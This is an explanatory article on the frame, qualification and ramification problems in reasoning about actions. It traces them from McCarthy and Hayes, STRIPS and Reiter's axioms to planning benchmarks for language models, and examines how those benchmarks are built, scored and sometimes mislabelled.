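# How language models reason about what an action changes, what it leaves alone and what can block it

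## Actions, states and the three problems

Reasoning about actions and change is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to predict the state of the world after an action. It grew out of attempts in the late 1950s and 1960s to write programs that decide what to do by logical deduction, and automated planning still depends on it. Three problems have occupied the field. The frame problem is that an action leaves most facts unchanged, and a reasoner has to infer that all of them still hold. The qualification problem is that an action can fail for more reasons than anyone could write down. The ramification problem is that an action can have unlisted effects that follow from general laws. Language models now make such predictions when they plan a delivery, answer a question about a recipe or edit files on a computer, and they run into the same problems in a different form.

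Much of the vocabulary comes from *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). The paper defines a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so a reasoner works with partial facts about it. To express these facts, McCarthy and Hayes introduced the fluent, a function that takes a situation and returns a value. For example, "It is raining in Edinburgh" is a fluent that returns true for situations in which it is raining there and false for all others. Another function, *result*, takes a person, an action and a situation and returns the situation that follows when the person performs the action.

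In planning research, a fluent is a fact about the world that can change over time, such as where a truck is, and a state is the set of all fluents true at one moment. An action's preconditions are the conditions that must hold for it to be possible or to have its normal effect. Its effects are the fluents it makes true or false. Projection means working out the state that results from an action or a sequence of actions.

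### The STRIPS update

The simplest precise version of all this takes its name from a planning program that Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, a planning benchmark for language models, give the modern definition. There is a fixed set F of propositions, each of them true or false. A state s is a subset of F: the propositions in s are true and the others are false. Every action a comes with three sets, its preconditions pre(a), the fluents it makes true, add(a), and the fluents it makes false, del(a). The action is applicable in s if

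pre(a) ⊆ s

and the state that results is

(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The new state is the old state with everything in del(a) removed and then everything in add(a) added. A sequence of actions is a plan if each action is applicable in the state reached just before it and the last state contains the goal.

Suppose there are two towns, A and B. Truck 1 stands at A with a parcel on board, and truck 2 is parked at A as well. The state is

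s = {at(truck1, A), at(truck2, A), in(parcel, truck1), at(parcel, A)}.

Now truck 1 drives to B. The obvious description of drive(truck1, A, B) is

pre = {at(truck1, A)}, del = {at(truck1, A)}, add = {at(truck1, B)}.

The one precondition is in s, so the action is applicable. Striking out at(truck1, A) leaves three fluents, and putting in at(truck1, B) gives

{at(truck1, B), at(truck2, A), in(parcel, truck1), at(parcel, A)}.

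Truck 2 is correctly still at A, even though nobody wrote a line saying that it stays there. The frame problem is how to represent and infer what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Here the update rule solves it by copying every fact it does not delete. The assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it is called persistence, or inertia.

In the new state, the parcel is inside truck 1, which is at B, but it is also still at A. This breaks a state constraint, a law that every state must satisfy, in this case that a parcel inside a truck is wherever the truck is. The parcel's move is an indirect effect of the drive, a change that follows from the direct effect (the truck moved) together with that law. The ramification problem is how to infer such changes when no action description lists them. The two problems conflict, because the rule that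 correctly keeps truck 2 at A also wrongly leaves the parcel there.

One manual fix is to add the parcel's move to the effects of driving. But effects in plain STRIPS are unconditional, so driving then needs a separate version for every possible load, which for ten parcels means 1,024 versions for each truck and route. Modellers usually avoid the problem through their choice of fluents. In the standard logistics domain, loading a parcel deletes its location and adds the fact that it is in the truck, so a parcel in transit has no location of its own that could become outdated, and its position is found by looking up the truck's. This works only because a person noticed the indirect effect beforehand and designed around it.

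The description requires only that truck 1 be at A, so if the truck has a flat tyre, the formula puts it at B while the real truck stays at A. The modeller can add sound tyres to the preconditions, then fuel, the ignition key, an open road and a driver who is awake, and the list will still be incomplete. This is the qualification problem. The preconditions of a real action cannot all be listed, yet one must still act and predict. McCarthy and Hayes described this problem before it had a name, using the example of looking up someone's number and telephoning them. The page may be torn out of the directory, the number may be inked over, the caller may be blind, or the telephone system may be out of order. They gave seven such possibilities and remarked that "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish". They very tentatively suggested writing rules about what *normally* happens,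 and later work on defaults about abnormal circumstances took up that idea.

### One axiom for every unchanged fact

STRIPS gets persistence from a computational step. Earlier logical accounts had no such step, which gave rise to the frame problem. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that could prove, in first-order logic, that a strategy would reach its goal. In their telephone example, the strategy is to look up a person's number and dial it. The premises are that the caller has a directory and a telephone, the other person is listed and is at home, looking up a number lets the caller know it, and dialling the number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. The proof fails because these premises do not imply that the caller still has the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person is still at home. McCarthy and Hayes fixed this by adding these facts to the premise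 about looking up numbers, a repair they called "quite ad hoc".

The problem arises because a conclusion follows deductively from premises only if it holds in every world where the premises hold. Suppose the only premise is that truck 1 is at B after it drives there. That premise holds in worlds where truck 2 stays put and in worlds where truck 2 rolls to B on its own, so truck 2's location after the drive does not follow. Ruling out the worlds where truck 2 moves requires a frame axiom, such as "if truck 2 is at A, it is still at A after truck 1 drives", and other fluents and actions require more axioms. McCarthy and Hayes estimated that n actions and m fluents might require mn of them.

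The two-town example has 12 possible actions (each truck can drive in either direction, and either truck can load or unload the parcel in either town) and eight fluents (each truck at A or B, the parcel at A or B, the parcel in truck 1 or truck 2). That makes 96 action-fluent pairs. Each drive directly changes two fluents and each loading or unloading changes one, which accounts for 16 pairs. The other 80 each need a frame axiom, and eight of those axioms need an exception for a parcel on board. In *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a standard textbook, Brachman and Levesque (2003) count two axioms per pair, one to keep a true fluent true and one to keep a false fluent false, so 160 would be fairer. With ten trucks, ten towns and fifty parcels, there are 1,100 fluents, 10,900 actions and about 12 million pairs.

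Variables reduce this number considerably, because one sentence can cover every truck and every parcel. The number then depends on how many kinds of action there are, multiplied by how many kinds of fluent. Adding a new kind of action still requires many new statements. For example, someone who adds repainting a truck must also state that repainting does not move the truck, does not unload it, and so on for every other kind of fluent.

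One would instead like to write a single general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* explains, classical logic cannot accommodate such a rule because classical logic is monotonic, which means that new premises can add conclusions but never remove any. A rule with an open-ended set of exceptions requires conclusions that can be withdrawn. For example, "Moving an object does not change its colour" is a good rule until someone moves the object into a pot of paint, and then the conclusion that its colour is unchanged must be withdrawn. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, which allow this, but the Yale shooting problem, a small puzzle about a loaded gun, soon showed that the naive versions give wrong predictions.

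### Reiter's successor state axioms

In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter, building on others' work, found a way to avoid the long list of frame axioms while staying within classical logic. Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (1990) credits Andrew Haas with the idea of stating which actions a given change *requires*. For example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down. One such axiom can replace many frame axioms because it rules out every other action as a cause of the change. Reiter showed how to derive these axioms mechanically from the effect axioms that a modeller has already written.

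Brachman and Levesque go through the construction. For a given fluent F, collect every effect axiom that makes F true and merge them into one condition P(a, s), which holds when action a, done in situation s, makes F true. Do the same for the axioms that make F false and call that condition N(a, s). Then assume that these conditions are complete, so that nothing else ever changes F. Assume as well that no action makes F both true and false, and that actions with different names are different actions. Under these assumptions everything about F collapses into one successor state axiom, in which do(a, s) stands for the situation after a:

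F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s)).

A fact F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was already true and the action did not make it false. Applied to trucks, the axiom is that a truck is at town y after an action if and only if the action was that truck driving to y, or the truck was already at y and the action was not that truck driving away. Loading, unloading and the movements of other trucks do not appear in the axiom, so it follows by logic alone that they leave the truck where it is.

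Each fluent has one successor state axiom, and each action has one precondition axiom. In the two-town example, eight successor state axioms replace both the effect axioms and the 80 or 160 frame axioms. With variables, three successor state axioms are enough for any number of trucks, towns and parcels. The axioms don't become very long, because each grows only with the number of actions that affect its fluent, which is usually small.

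For a single fluent, the STRIPS update has the same form as Reiter's axioms. The fluent is in the new state if add(a) contains it, or if it was in the old state and del(a) does not contain it. But STRIPS needs the complete current state, whereas Reiter's axioms also work when much of it is unknown. For example, a reasoner that does not know where truck 2 is can still deduce that loading the parcel did not move the truck.

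Reiter titled the paper "a simple solution (sometimes)", and the method does have restrictions. It needs deterministic actions, so the effect "the coin lands heads or tails" does not fit the required form. It also does not find indirect effects. Unless the modeller writes an axiom under which a parcel changes town when the truck it is in drives, the parcel stays at A. Lormand (1998), in the encyclopedia article *Frame Problem*, objects to the completeness assumption, which takes for granted that all the possible causes of a change are known. On this account, Reiter avoids huge numbers of axioms by using "hugely and implausibly bold" ones. The assumption is reasonable in a warehouse database but false on a public road, where someone may tow the truck away, so the proposed solution to the frame problem shifts part of the difficulty to the qualification problem.

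Reasoning with successor state axioms can also take a lot of computing time. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the representational frame problem, which these axioms solve, from an inferential one, which they leave open. The axioms are short, but to work out the state after twenty actions, a prover must still show at every step that each unchanged fluent kept its value. STRIPS avoids this problem as well, because its update touches only the fluents in add(a) and del(a). McCarthy and Hayes had sketched a similar approach in 1969. They proposed attaching fluents to a "frame" and describing an action by the fluents it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged", as an assignment in a programming language changes one variable and leaves the rest of memory as it was.

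### The philosophers' frame problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logicians' problem is now "more-or-less solved", and several methods are good enough for logic-based work. The phrase "frame problem" has stayed in use mainly because philosophers adopted it in the late 1970s and 1980s for the larger question of how a thinker with many beliefs can tell which of them an event bears on.

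The entry's example is a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. This changes the cup's location but not the room temperature. It also moves any spoon lying in the cup, just as moving the truck moved the parcel inside it. A robot with a small database can go through all its beliefs one by one, but a robot that knows about as much as a person cannot do that every time it turns a motor. Most symbolic programs follow what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy and change only the entries that the action obviously concerns. This is quick, but it misses indirect effects such as the spoon's movement. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the phrase "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" for the question of how the robot could ever know that it had revised enough.

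Which effects of an action are relevant depends on the task, so a robot told to consider only what is relevant still has to work out what that is. When it moves a cup, the relevant effect is that the cup can now be filled if it is making tea, but the bare patch of shelf if it is cleaning the cupboard. Rules for deciding which context the robot is in would need further rules for applying them, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that this regress has no end. McDermott replied that people overlook consequences too, so a machine need not be perfect. Fodor granted that people are limited but said that this does not explain how they separate the relevant from the irrelevant as well as they do.

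McDermott and Hayes also objected that none of this has much to do with the original problem, and Lormand describes the connection as superficial. They are right on the narrow point that Reiter's axioms are no worse for leaving open what is relevant, because the modeller decided that when choosing the fluents. This distinction matters when interpreting test results. A planning benchmark supplies fixed lists of fluents and actions, so it can measure persistence and the handling of stated effects, but it has little bearing on Fodor's question. An open question about a kitchen, where nobody has listed what might matter, comes much closer to it.

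### When the next state is text

These problems still apply to language models, even though a model does not prove theorems and nobody writes frame axioms for it. A model has no update rule. It takes a description in words and generates text a fragment at a time, and it has to express the next state, or an answer that depends on the next state, in that text. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that a fact from the description will be carried over unchanged.

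In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) give a model the current state, a single action and an English description of the domain, and ask for the state of every object afterwards. They then pass the answer back in with the next action, until the sequence ends. In one example, truck 2 drives from one depot to another. The model has to write the truck's new location and also repeat everything that stayed the same, such as that crate 0 is on pallet 6 with nothing on top of it and that truck 1 is at distributor 0 and empty. STRIPS carries unchanged facts over automatically, but here the model has to rewrite each one after every action, so the risk of an error accumulates. If a model copied each fact correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get through 19 actions with 50 facts without an error only about 39% of the time.

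A question can also ask only for the changes. Kokel and colleagues describe a scene in which four packages, a truck and an aeroplane are all at the same location, and ask which propositions become true and which become false when package p3 goes into the truck. In the right answer, one proposition becomes true and one becomes false. The question still tests persistence, because a model that also reports a change in one of the other three packages is wrong.

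Wu and Liu matched wrong answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, 2024 models that have since been replaced, to the classical problems. In some answers, objects unrelated to an action changed state, which is a plain failure of persistence. Their other matches are looser. Their example of ramification is a model that moves one block off another and misses that the lower block is now clear. The usual planning version of the blocks world lists this as an effect of the action, so the model missed something stated and did not need to infer anything. They use qualification to cover models that overlooked preconditions which already held, and models, especially GPT-4o-mini, that added preconditions of their own and so declared a possible action impossible. Both are mistakes about applicability, which is whether all the *stated* preconditions hold, while the qualification problem proper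 concerns unstated ones.

A planner works only from the conditions in its description, but a language model can add preconditions unprompted, such as a flat tyre, a dead battery or a closed bridge, because its training text covers them. Raising them is an error in a formal puzzle, where the listed conditions are meant to be complete, but may be the most useful part of advice to someone about to set off with a parcel. The model has to infer from the wording which kind of question it has been given.

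## How the tests are built and scored

The main benchmarks avoid this ambiguity by drawing all their questions from planning domains, the small artificial worlds that researchers use to compare planning programs. In one domain, for example, trucks deliver parcels, and in another a robot hand stacks blocks. Each domain has fixed kinds of objects, fluents and actions, which researchers describe in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard notation for actions, preconditions, effects and goals. They treat the description as complete, so a program can work out exactly what each action changes and when it is possible, and can generate thousands of questions with their answers.

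### From a planning domain to a question

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) uses eight domains from the 1998 to 2014 editions of the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand stacks blocks on a table. In Depots, hoists load crates onto trucks, and in Grippers, a robot with two grippers carries objects between rooms.

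The benchmark was built in four stages. First, Handa and colleagues generated ten problems for each domain, each with a starting state and a goal. Fast Downward, a planning program, found a plan for each problem, meaning a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and VAL, a plan checker, confirmed that each plan worked. Second, Python templates translated the domains and plans into answer set programming, a logic language whose solvers compute what follows from a set of rules. Third, a solver computed every state along each plan, which fluents hold in it, and which actions are possible or impossible there. Fourth, templates turned these results into English questions.

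The answers come from the computed states. If a question asks which facts are true of a block after ten actions, the answer is the facts the solver listed for that block after the tenth. To make the wording less mechanical, the templates had up to three phrasings for each object, action and fluent, and the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then paraphrased the result. Three volunteers rated samples for naturalness and gave the templates 4.2 out of 5 and the paraphrases 4.5.

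The test set has 3,498 questions, of which 2,195 are true/false and 1,303 are open. Each involves a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions, and a separate training set of about 149,000 questions also includes sequences of 5 and 15. Some questions are about one object, and others are about the whole state, the possible actions or the effects of the last action. Others involve counting, and 1,397 are composite questions that combine up to three of the other kinds. One composite question asks for every fact about a satellite just before the first impossible action in a sequence.

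### What the main benchmarks ask

Three kinds of question recur in the tests: projection, applicability and plan verification. Plan verification means checking that each action in a sequence is applicable when its turn comes and that the goal holds at the end. ACPBench Hard, the benchmark by Kokel and colleagues, includes an example of each kind from a domain in which a ferry carries one car at a time between two ports.

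In the projection question, the ferry is at port 1 with car 2 on board, and nine other cars are waiting at the ports. The model has to list which facts become true and which become false when car 2 drives off. Two become true (car 2 is at port 1, the ferry is empty) and one becomes false (car 2 is on the ferry).

In the applicability question, the model has to list every action that is currently possible. The ferry is at port 0 with car 2 on board, seven cars are waiting there, and twelve are at port 1. The only possible actions are unloading car 2 and sailing to port 1, because the ferry is full and cannot take any of the waiting cars.

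In the verification question, the model must find the first action in a sequence of twelve that cannot be carried out. The ferry loads car 2, unloads it, loads it again and sails to port 1. The fifth action, loading car 2 once more, is impossible because the car is already on board.

Weinan He and others published TRAC (Textual Reasoning about Actions and Change) in 2023. It is the smallest of the five main benchmarks covered here and has about 15,000 true/false questions, all set in Blocksworld with at most five objects. The questions cover projection, applicability, plan verification and goal recognition. Handa and colleagues report that the longest action sequence has three steps, but Wu and Liu report five, and Liu is one of TRAC's creators.

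*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is broader, with eight tasks and about 26,250 prompts in Blocksworld and a parcel-delivery domain, Logistics. Six of the tasks require the model to produce a plan, such as an optimal plan or a new plan after an unexpected change like a parcel turning up in the wrong place. The other two are projection and plan verification. In projection, the model is given an executable sequence of actions and must describe the resulting state. In verification, a model that judges a plan invalid must also name the first action that cannot be carried out and at least one of its unmet preconditions or, if every action can be carried out but the plan misses the goal, an unmet goal condition.

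*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) breaks planning down into seven smaller skills and tests them in 13 domains with true/false and multiple-choice questions. Besides answering the three main kinds of question, the model must judge whether a fact could ever become true or an action could ever become possible, whether a plan contains unnecessary steps, and which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan.

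The wrong options determine what a question tests. For projection, all the facts fall into four groups: those that stay true, stay false, become true or become false. Each question includes one option from every group that is not empty, so the model has to recognise unchanged facts as well as changed ones. Verification questions always have the same four options: the sequence contains a malformed action, contains an inapplicable action, runs to the end without reaching the goal, or is a plan.

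ACPBench Hard keeps the 13 domains but replaces the fixed options with open questions. It adds an eighth task, naming an action that brings the goal one step closer. It has ten questions for each task in each domain, or 1,040 in all. In the projection task, the model lists only the changes, so the task tests unaffected facts less directly than the multiple-choice version does. In the verification task, the model names only the first inapplicable action, and the question leaves out the goal.

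| Benchmark | Domains | Tasks | Answer format | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC | 1 | 4 | True/false | Text matching |
| PlanBench | 2, plus obfuscated versions | 8 | Plans, states, verdicts with reasons | Planning and validation programs |
| ActionReasoningBench | 8 | 6 | True/false and open | Keyword matching, a language model, and people for indirect effects |
| ACPBench | 13 | 7 | True/false and multiple choice | Text matching |
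| ACPBench Hard | 13 | 8 | Open | Comparison with stored answers, planning programs |

Benchmark builders still use this method. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces NL-PDDL-Bench, in which a model translates English descriptions into PDDL and a planner checks whether the result runs. The problems scale up by adding objects.

### How the format affects the score

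A true/false question tests one judgement, and a guess is right half the time, whereas an open question can require many correct judgements at once. In the ferry question above, with 20 cars and two ports, there are 84 conceivable actions: 40 ways to load a car, 40 ways to unload one and four crossings, counting the meaningless ones from a port to itself. Suppose a model judged each action correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It would score 99% on true/false questions about single actions but produce the right complete list only about 43% of the time.

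Handa and colleagues found a gap of this kind in GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On applicability questions with a single action, it scored 93% in the true/false format and 27% in the open format. The questions also differ in content, because the open ones ask for every possible action in the resulting state or for the first impossible action in a sequence. But a planner or an agent has to find its own actions, so the open version is closer to what it needs. Kokel and colleagues also compared formats for GPT-4o and found more errors on open questions in every task except plan verification, where the open question needs only a number and the multiple-choice question requires telling four possibilities apart.

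ACPBench Hard uses exact-set scoring for projection and applicability. An answer earns one point if it contains every correct item and nothing else, and zero otherwise. The scoring is strict because a planner that overlooks possible actions can miss a solution, and one that invents actions can return a plan that does not work. But it does not measure how close a wrong answer came. When Kokel and colleagues gave partial credit for incomplete lists with no invented actions, the applicability score of o1-preview, an early reasoning-trained model from 2024, rose from 44% to 57%. The score of Mixtral 8x22B, an older model without such training, rose from 10% to 38%.

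A model can also lose credit on numbered answers by finding the right action but counting from one. In the ferry verification question, the fifth action is the impossible one, but the correct answer is 4 because the numbering starts at zero. On this task o1-preview scored 26%, and 86% of its wrong answers were off by exactly one, so its answer was either right or off by one about 90% of the time. Counting from one cannot explain all of these errors, because it would always make the answer too high, and some were too low. Still, the score is a poor measure of how often the model found the right part of the plan.

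Kokel and colleagues also limited most models to 1,000 tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text) and two models to 4,000. A model trained to reason can reach such a limit before it answers, and the result then looks the same as an error.

### Programs and language models as judges

Many questions have more than one right answer. In a PlanBench example, GPT-4 used six actions to put an orange block on a red one, while the stored plan used four. Valmeekam and colleagues counted GPT-4's plan as correct because it worked, although text matching would have marked it wrong. They check plans with VAL, which carries out each step according to the PDDL rules and then checks whether the goal has been reached. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes using VAL in training as well, by rewarding a model for plans that pass VAL instead of plans that match a reference text.

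Other questions need a planner to check the answer. One task in ACPBench Hard is to name a fact that can never become true. If the model's answer is not among the stored ones, a planner searches for a plan that makes the fact true, and the answer is wrong if it finds one. Another task is to name an action that moves one step closer to the goal. A planner computes the length of the shortest plan before and after that action, and the model earns the point if the length drops by one. These checks can take a lot of computing time, but the model's wording does not affect them as long as another program can extract the answer from the text.

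Handa and colleagues instead used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to judge whether an open answer meant the same as the stored one. A simpler measure of textual similarity gave a correct answer ("rgripper1 is free", where the key had "available") a lower score, 0.71, than an incorrect list of connections between locations, which scored 0.89. The judge got both right, but its explanation for the second cited a connection that does not appear in the printed key. The same model had also paraphrased the questions and was one of the models tested. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the judge's agreement with human graders, but the appendix contains only the judge's prompt, similarity scores and examples. Humans graded only the answers to questions on indirect effects.

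Handa and colleagues scored the true/false questions by keyword matching, searching each response for "true" or "false". The number of responses behind each score can be calculated from the standard errors they report, and it varies by model. For whole-state questions after one action, it is 64 for GPT-4o, 34 for Llama-3.1-70B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt included worked examples, the same category had 82 to 84 responses for each model. They apparently left out responses without a recognisable verdict instead of counting them as wrong, so these scores do not compare the models on the same questions.

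### Wrong labels and small samples

When a program generates the answers, a bug can put the same error into many questions. Wu and Liu found several labelling errors in ActionReasoningBench while inspecting their own results, and they suspect a systematic cause. Some sequences that contained an impossible action were labelled "possible", and some that contained none were labelled "impossible". Some labels in questions about states did not match the state that the actions produce. They corrected the errors they found but lacked the resources to check every question.

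Wu and Liu print an example of 19 actions in the Depots domain, labelled as a possible sequence. It fails at the second action, where hoist 1 is supposed to put down crate 2 but is holding nothing. The actions are in alphabetical order, which Wu and Liu do not mention, and they can be rearranged into a sequence that works from beginning to end. The solver probably labelled a correct plan, and a later step then sorted its actions by name. Sorting changes what a plan does, although it is harmless for the facts of a state. If this is the main cause of wrong labels, questions about a single action are unaffected and those about 10 or 19 actions are the least reliable, which would exaggerate how much models' performance declines on longer sequences.

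PlanBench also contains an error. In one of its worked examples, the fastest plan has two five-minute flights, one minute of loading and one of unloading, but the total is given as 4 minutes, the number of actions, instead of 12. The model sees this example before it answers, so the prompt shows it the wrong way to add up the times.

Many of the published scores are imprecise because they come from few questions. On ActionReasoningBench's open questions about indirect effects, o1-preview answered 7 of 38 correctly (18.4%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 33%. Some scores in the same table are based on three questions. ACPBench Hard has ten questions per task in each domain, so one answer changes the score for that task and domain by ten percentage points. Across all 13 domains, each task has 130 questions, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points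 either way.

### Familiar domains and changed names

Blocksworld and Logistics have appeared in papers and competition files for decades, so a model may have learned their rules, or even typical plans, from its training text. It could then answer correctly without using the description in the prompt. Handa and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o relied on its training in this way, because it often left out fluents that they had added to the published domains. One remedy is to write a new domain. For ACPBench, Kokel and colleagues wrote Swap, in which people exchange items.

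A cheaper remedy is an obfuscated domain, in which meaningless or misleading names replace the original ones. Valmeekam and colleagues rename the actions, fluents and objects throughout the description and leave the rules as they were. In one version, Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". A block with nothing on top has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". The ordinary rule that the hand can pick up only a clear block from the table, and only when empty, turns into the rule that "attack" requires province, planet and harmony. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. (The Mystery domain in ActionReasoningBench is something else, a 1998 transport domain with limited fuel.)

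A planning program uses only the rules, so changing the names in a problem doesn't change the plans it finds. In 2023, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 34% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, 4% of those with misleading names and 2% of those with random names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's score on the ordinary problems came more from pattern matching than from reasoning.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the action and fluent names replaced. The model produced valid plans for 27 problems (67.5%) with the original names and 16 (40%) with all names replaced. It always attempted a plan, and the additional failures came from malformed or inapplicable actions. Forty problems are too few to show whether each further replacement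 reduces the number of valid plans, and the result covers only one model and one domain.

If a model's score drops when the names change, the model depends on the names, but the drop doesn't show why. The model may have memorised the domain, or it may find meaningless words harder to keep track of, as a person would. Debnath and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they describe in terms of how easily a model can interpret the symbols. Misleading names make the task harder still, because the model has to ignore the ordinary meaning of a word like "attack". A model that does equally well under all names has passed a more informative test, but only if it hasn't seen the obfuscated version before. The Mystery Blocksworld prompts have been public since 2022 and may now be in training data. PlanBench includes code for generating other names, so a tester can use a new set each time.

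### Worlds with no hidden conditions

Changing the names in a domain does not make it more realistic. Wu and Liu acknowledge that the available benchmarks are synthetic "toy" worlds, but argue that a model that fails in them is even less likely to succeed in uncertain, open-ended settings. The experiments with changed names give some reason to doubt this, because models do better when the words are familiar, and a real kitchen or warehouse is full of familiar things.

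Success in these domains may not carry over to other settings either. The domains state every precondition, so the qualification problem cannot arise in them. Most of them also list an action's indirect effects among its ordinary effects, so Handa and colleagues had to add indirect effects of their own, such as a rule that a block is "stable" when it is clear and on the table. Logistics does not represent a truck's tyres, for example, so a high score on applicability there is no evidence that a model would think to check them.

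## Keeping unaffected facts unchanged

A model that predicts the next state can get persistence wrong in three ways. In the two-town example, truck 1 drives from A to B while truck 2 stays parked at A. The model may put truck 2 at B, although the drive did not move it. It may leave truck 2 out of the new state, so its location is missing when the next action is applied. Or it may leave truck 1 at A, keeping a fact that the drive changed.

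A single accuracy figure hides these differences, and it can also be high for a model that only copies the previous state. In *Can You Follow Me?*, Yang and Ettinger (2023) gave ChatGPT a game with ten boxes and ten keys. Each step opens one box and takes one key, so it changes two of the 20 facts. A program that repeated the previous state would get 90% of the facts right but never a whole state. Yang and Ettinger therefore scored both individual facts and whole states. With two worked examples, ChatGPT got 92% of the facts right but only 22% of the whole states.

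### Rewriting the state or reporting the changes

The form of the answer affects which mistakes are likely. A model that rewrites the whole state can drop or alter any unaffected fact. If a model reports only the changes, every fact it leaves out keeps its old value, as in STRIPS, so omitting truck 2 causes no error. But if it omits truck 1's move, truck 1 stays at A, and the answer doesn't look incomplete.

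Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, compared the two forms using GPT-4. In 31 text games about everyday science, they recorded the state before and after each action as a structured list of about ten objects and their properties. GPT-4 received the rules, the true current state and one action, and wrote either the complete next state or only the differences. In separate runs, it predicted the direct effects of the action (turning on the tap means the tap is on), what the game then does by itself (the cup in the sink fills), or both at once. The sample had 2,954 cases, with up to ten for each kind of action in which something changes and up to ten in which nothing does.

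| What GPT-4 predicted | Does the state change? | Correct, whole state rewritten | Correct, only differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effects | No | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| Direct effects | Yes | 77.1% | 68.4% |
| The game's own changes | No | 73.8% | 92.3% |
| The game's own changes | Yes | 38.6% | 22.2% |
| Both together | No | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Both together | Yes | 59.9% | 51.6% |

When an action changes nothing, the correct full answer is a copy of the input. For direct effects, GPT-4 produced that copy 77.5% of the time and correctly reported "no differences" 90.2% of the time. Apart from formatting mistakes, a list of differences can be wrong here only if it includes an invented change, so about 10 in 100 answers did. Full answers failed about 13 more times per 100, probably because of copying errors.

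When something does change, reporting only the differences lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated output format caused the drop, though a drop would also be expected if a short list makes a change easy to overlook. The loss also depends on who wrote the rules. The table covers rules written by people. With rules that a language model wrote from the game's code, the differences format did slightly better on both kinds of change together (59.5% against 59.0%) and clearly better on the game's own changes (49.7% against 44.1%).

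Wang and colleagues sorted the errors in rewritten states into wrong new values and old values that GPT-4 had failed to update. Outdated values were more common when GPT-4 had to predict an action's direct effects and the game's own changes together. It then focused on the direct effects and failed to update properties that it updated correctly when asked only about the game's own changes.

Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, still cites their game results as establishing that prompted language models are unreliable simulators. *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a model on the same game data. Reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward beat imitation training by 34.7 points on cases where nothing changes and by 8.9 points on cases where something does. Training therefore seems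 to improve copying a state much more easily than predicting a change.

Newer models were given different tests, so their figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4's. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the exact text that a simulated environment returns after an action. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 77% right after three worked examples, GPT-5 67% and GPT-4o 57%. Without examples, GPT-5 got 35%, less than GPT-4o-mini's 45%. Three examples are unlikely to have taught GPT-5 how a household works, so many of its failures without them were probably failures to match the expected wording. Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, reached 99.9% after training on about 40,000 recorded episodes.

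*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2026. In one part of the test, a model receives the starting state of a simulated world and predicts which fields will change and what their new values will be. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of predicted changes that are right with the share of actual changes that the model predicted, so missed and invented changes both lower it. When the prompt spelled out the rules, Kimi K3 scored 0.72, Qwen-3.8-Max 0.67 and GPT 5.6 Luna 0.26. When the prompt described the rules only in general terms, no model scored above 0.15. The models could often still tell which rules would apply but got the resulting values wrong. These worlds also contain processes that run by themselves, the part that GPT-4 did worst on in 2024. Models get no credit for the many fields they correctly leave unchanged, so the test measures the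 prediction of change more than persistence.

### Facts that no action can change

Some facts in a planning domain are permanent. In Visitall, a robot moves around a grid, and no action changes which squares are connected. Handa and colleagues call such facts static properties and distinguish them from base fluents, which actions change directly, such as what a robot's gripper is holding. Questions about static properties are a good way to test persistence alone, because the answer is in the starting description whatever the robot does.

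Handa and colleagues report that accuracy on static properties falls as action sequences get longer, while accuracy on base fluents holds steady. On true/false questions, as sequences grew from one action to 19, accuracy on static properties fell from 80% to 68% for Llama-3.1-70B, from 73% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. On base fluents, the two Llama models ended within two points of where they started, and GPT-4o rose from 81% to 90%. They suggest that the models overlook static facts in long sequences because no action mentions them. They compare this to the needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which models struggle to recall one detail from a long text.

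The decline is uncertain. The published percentages and standard errors imply that GPT-4o answered 23 of 27 questions correctly after one action and 24 of 29 after 19 actions. The larger drops for the Llama models are based on 28 to 40 answers at each length and are only 1.3 and 1.0 times their standard errors, so chance could easily have produced them.

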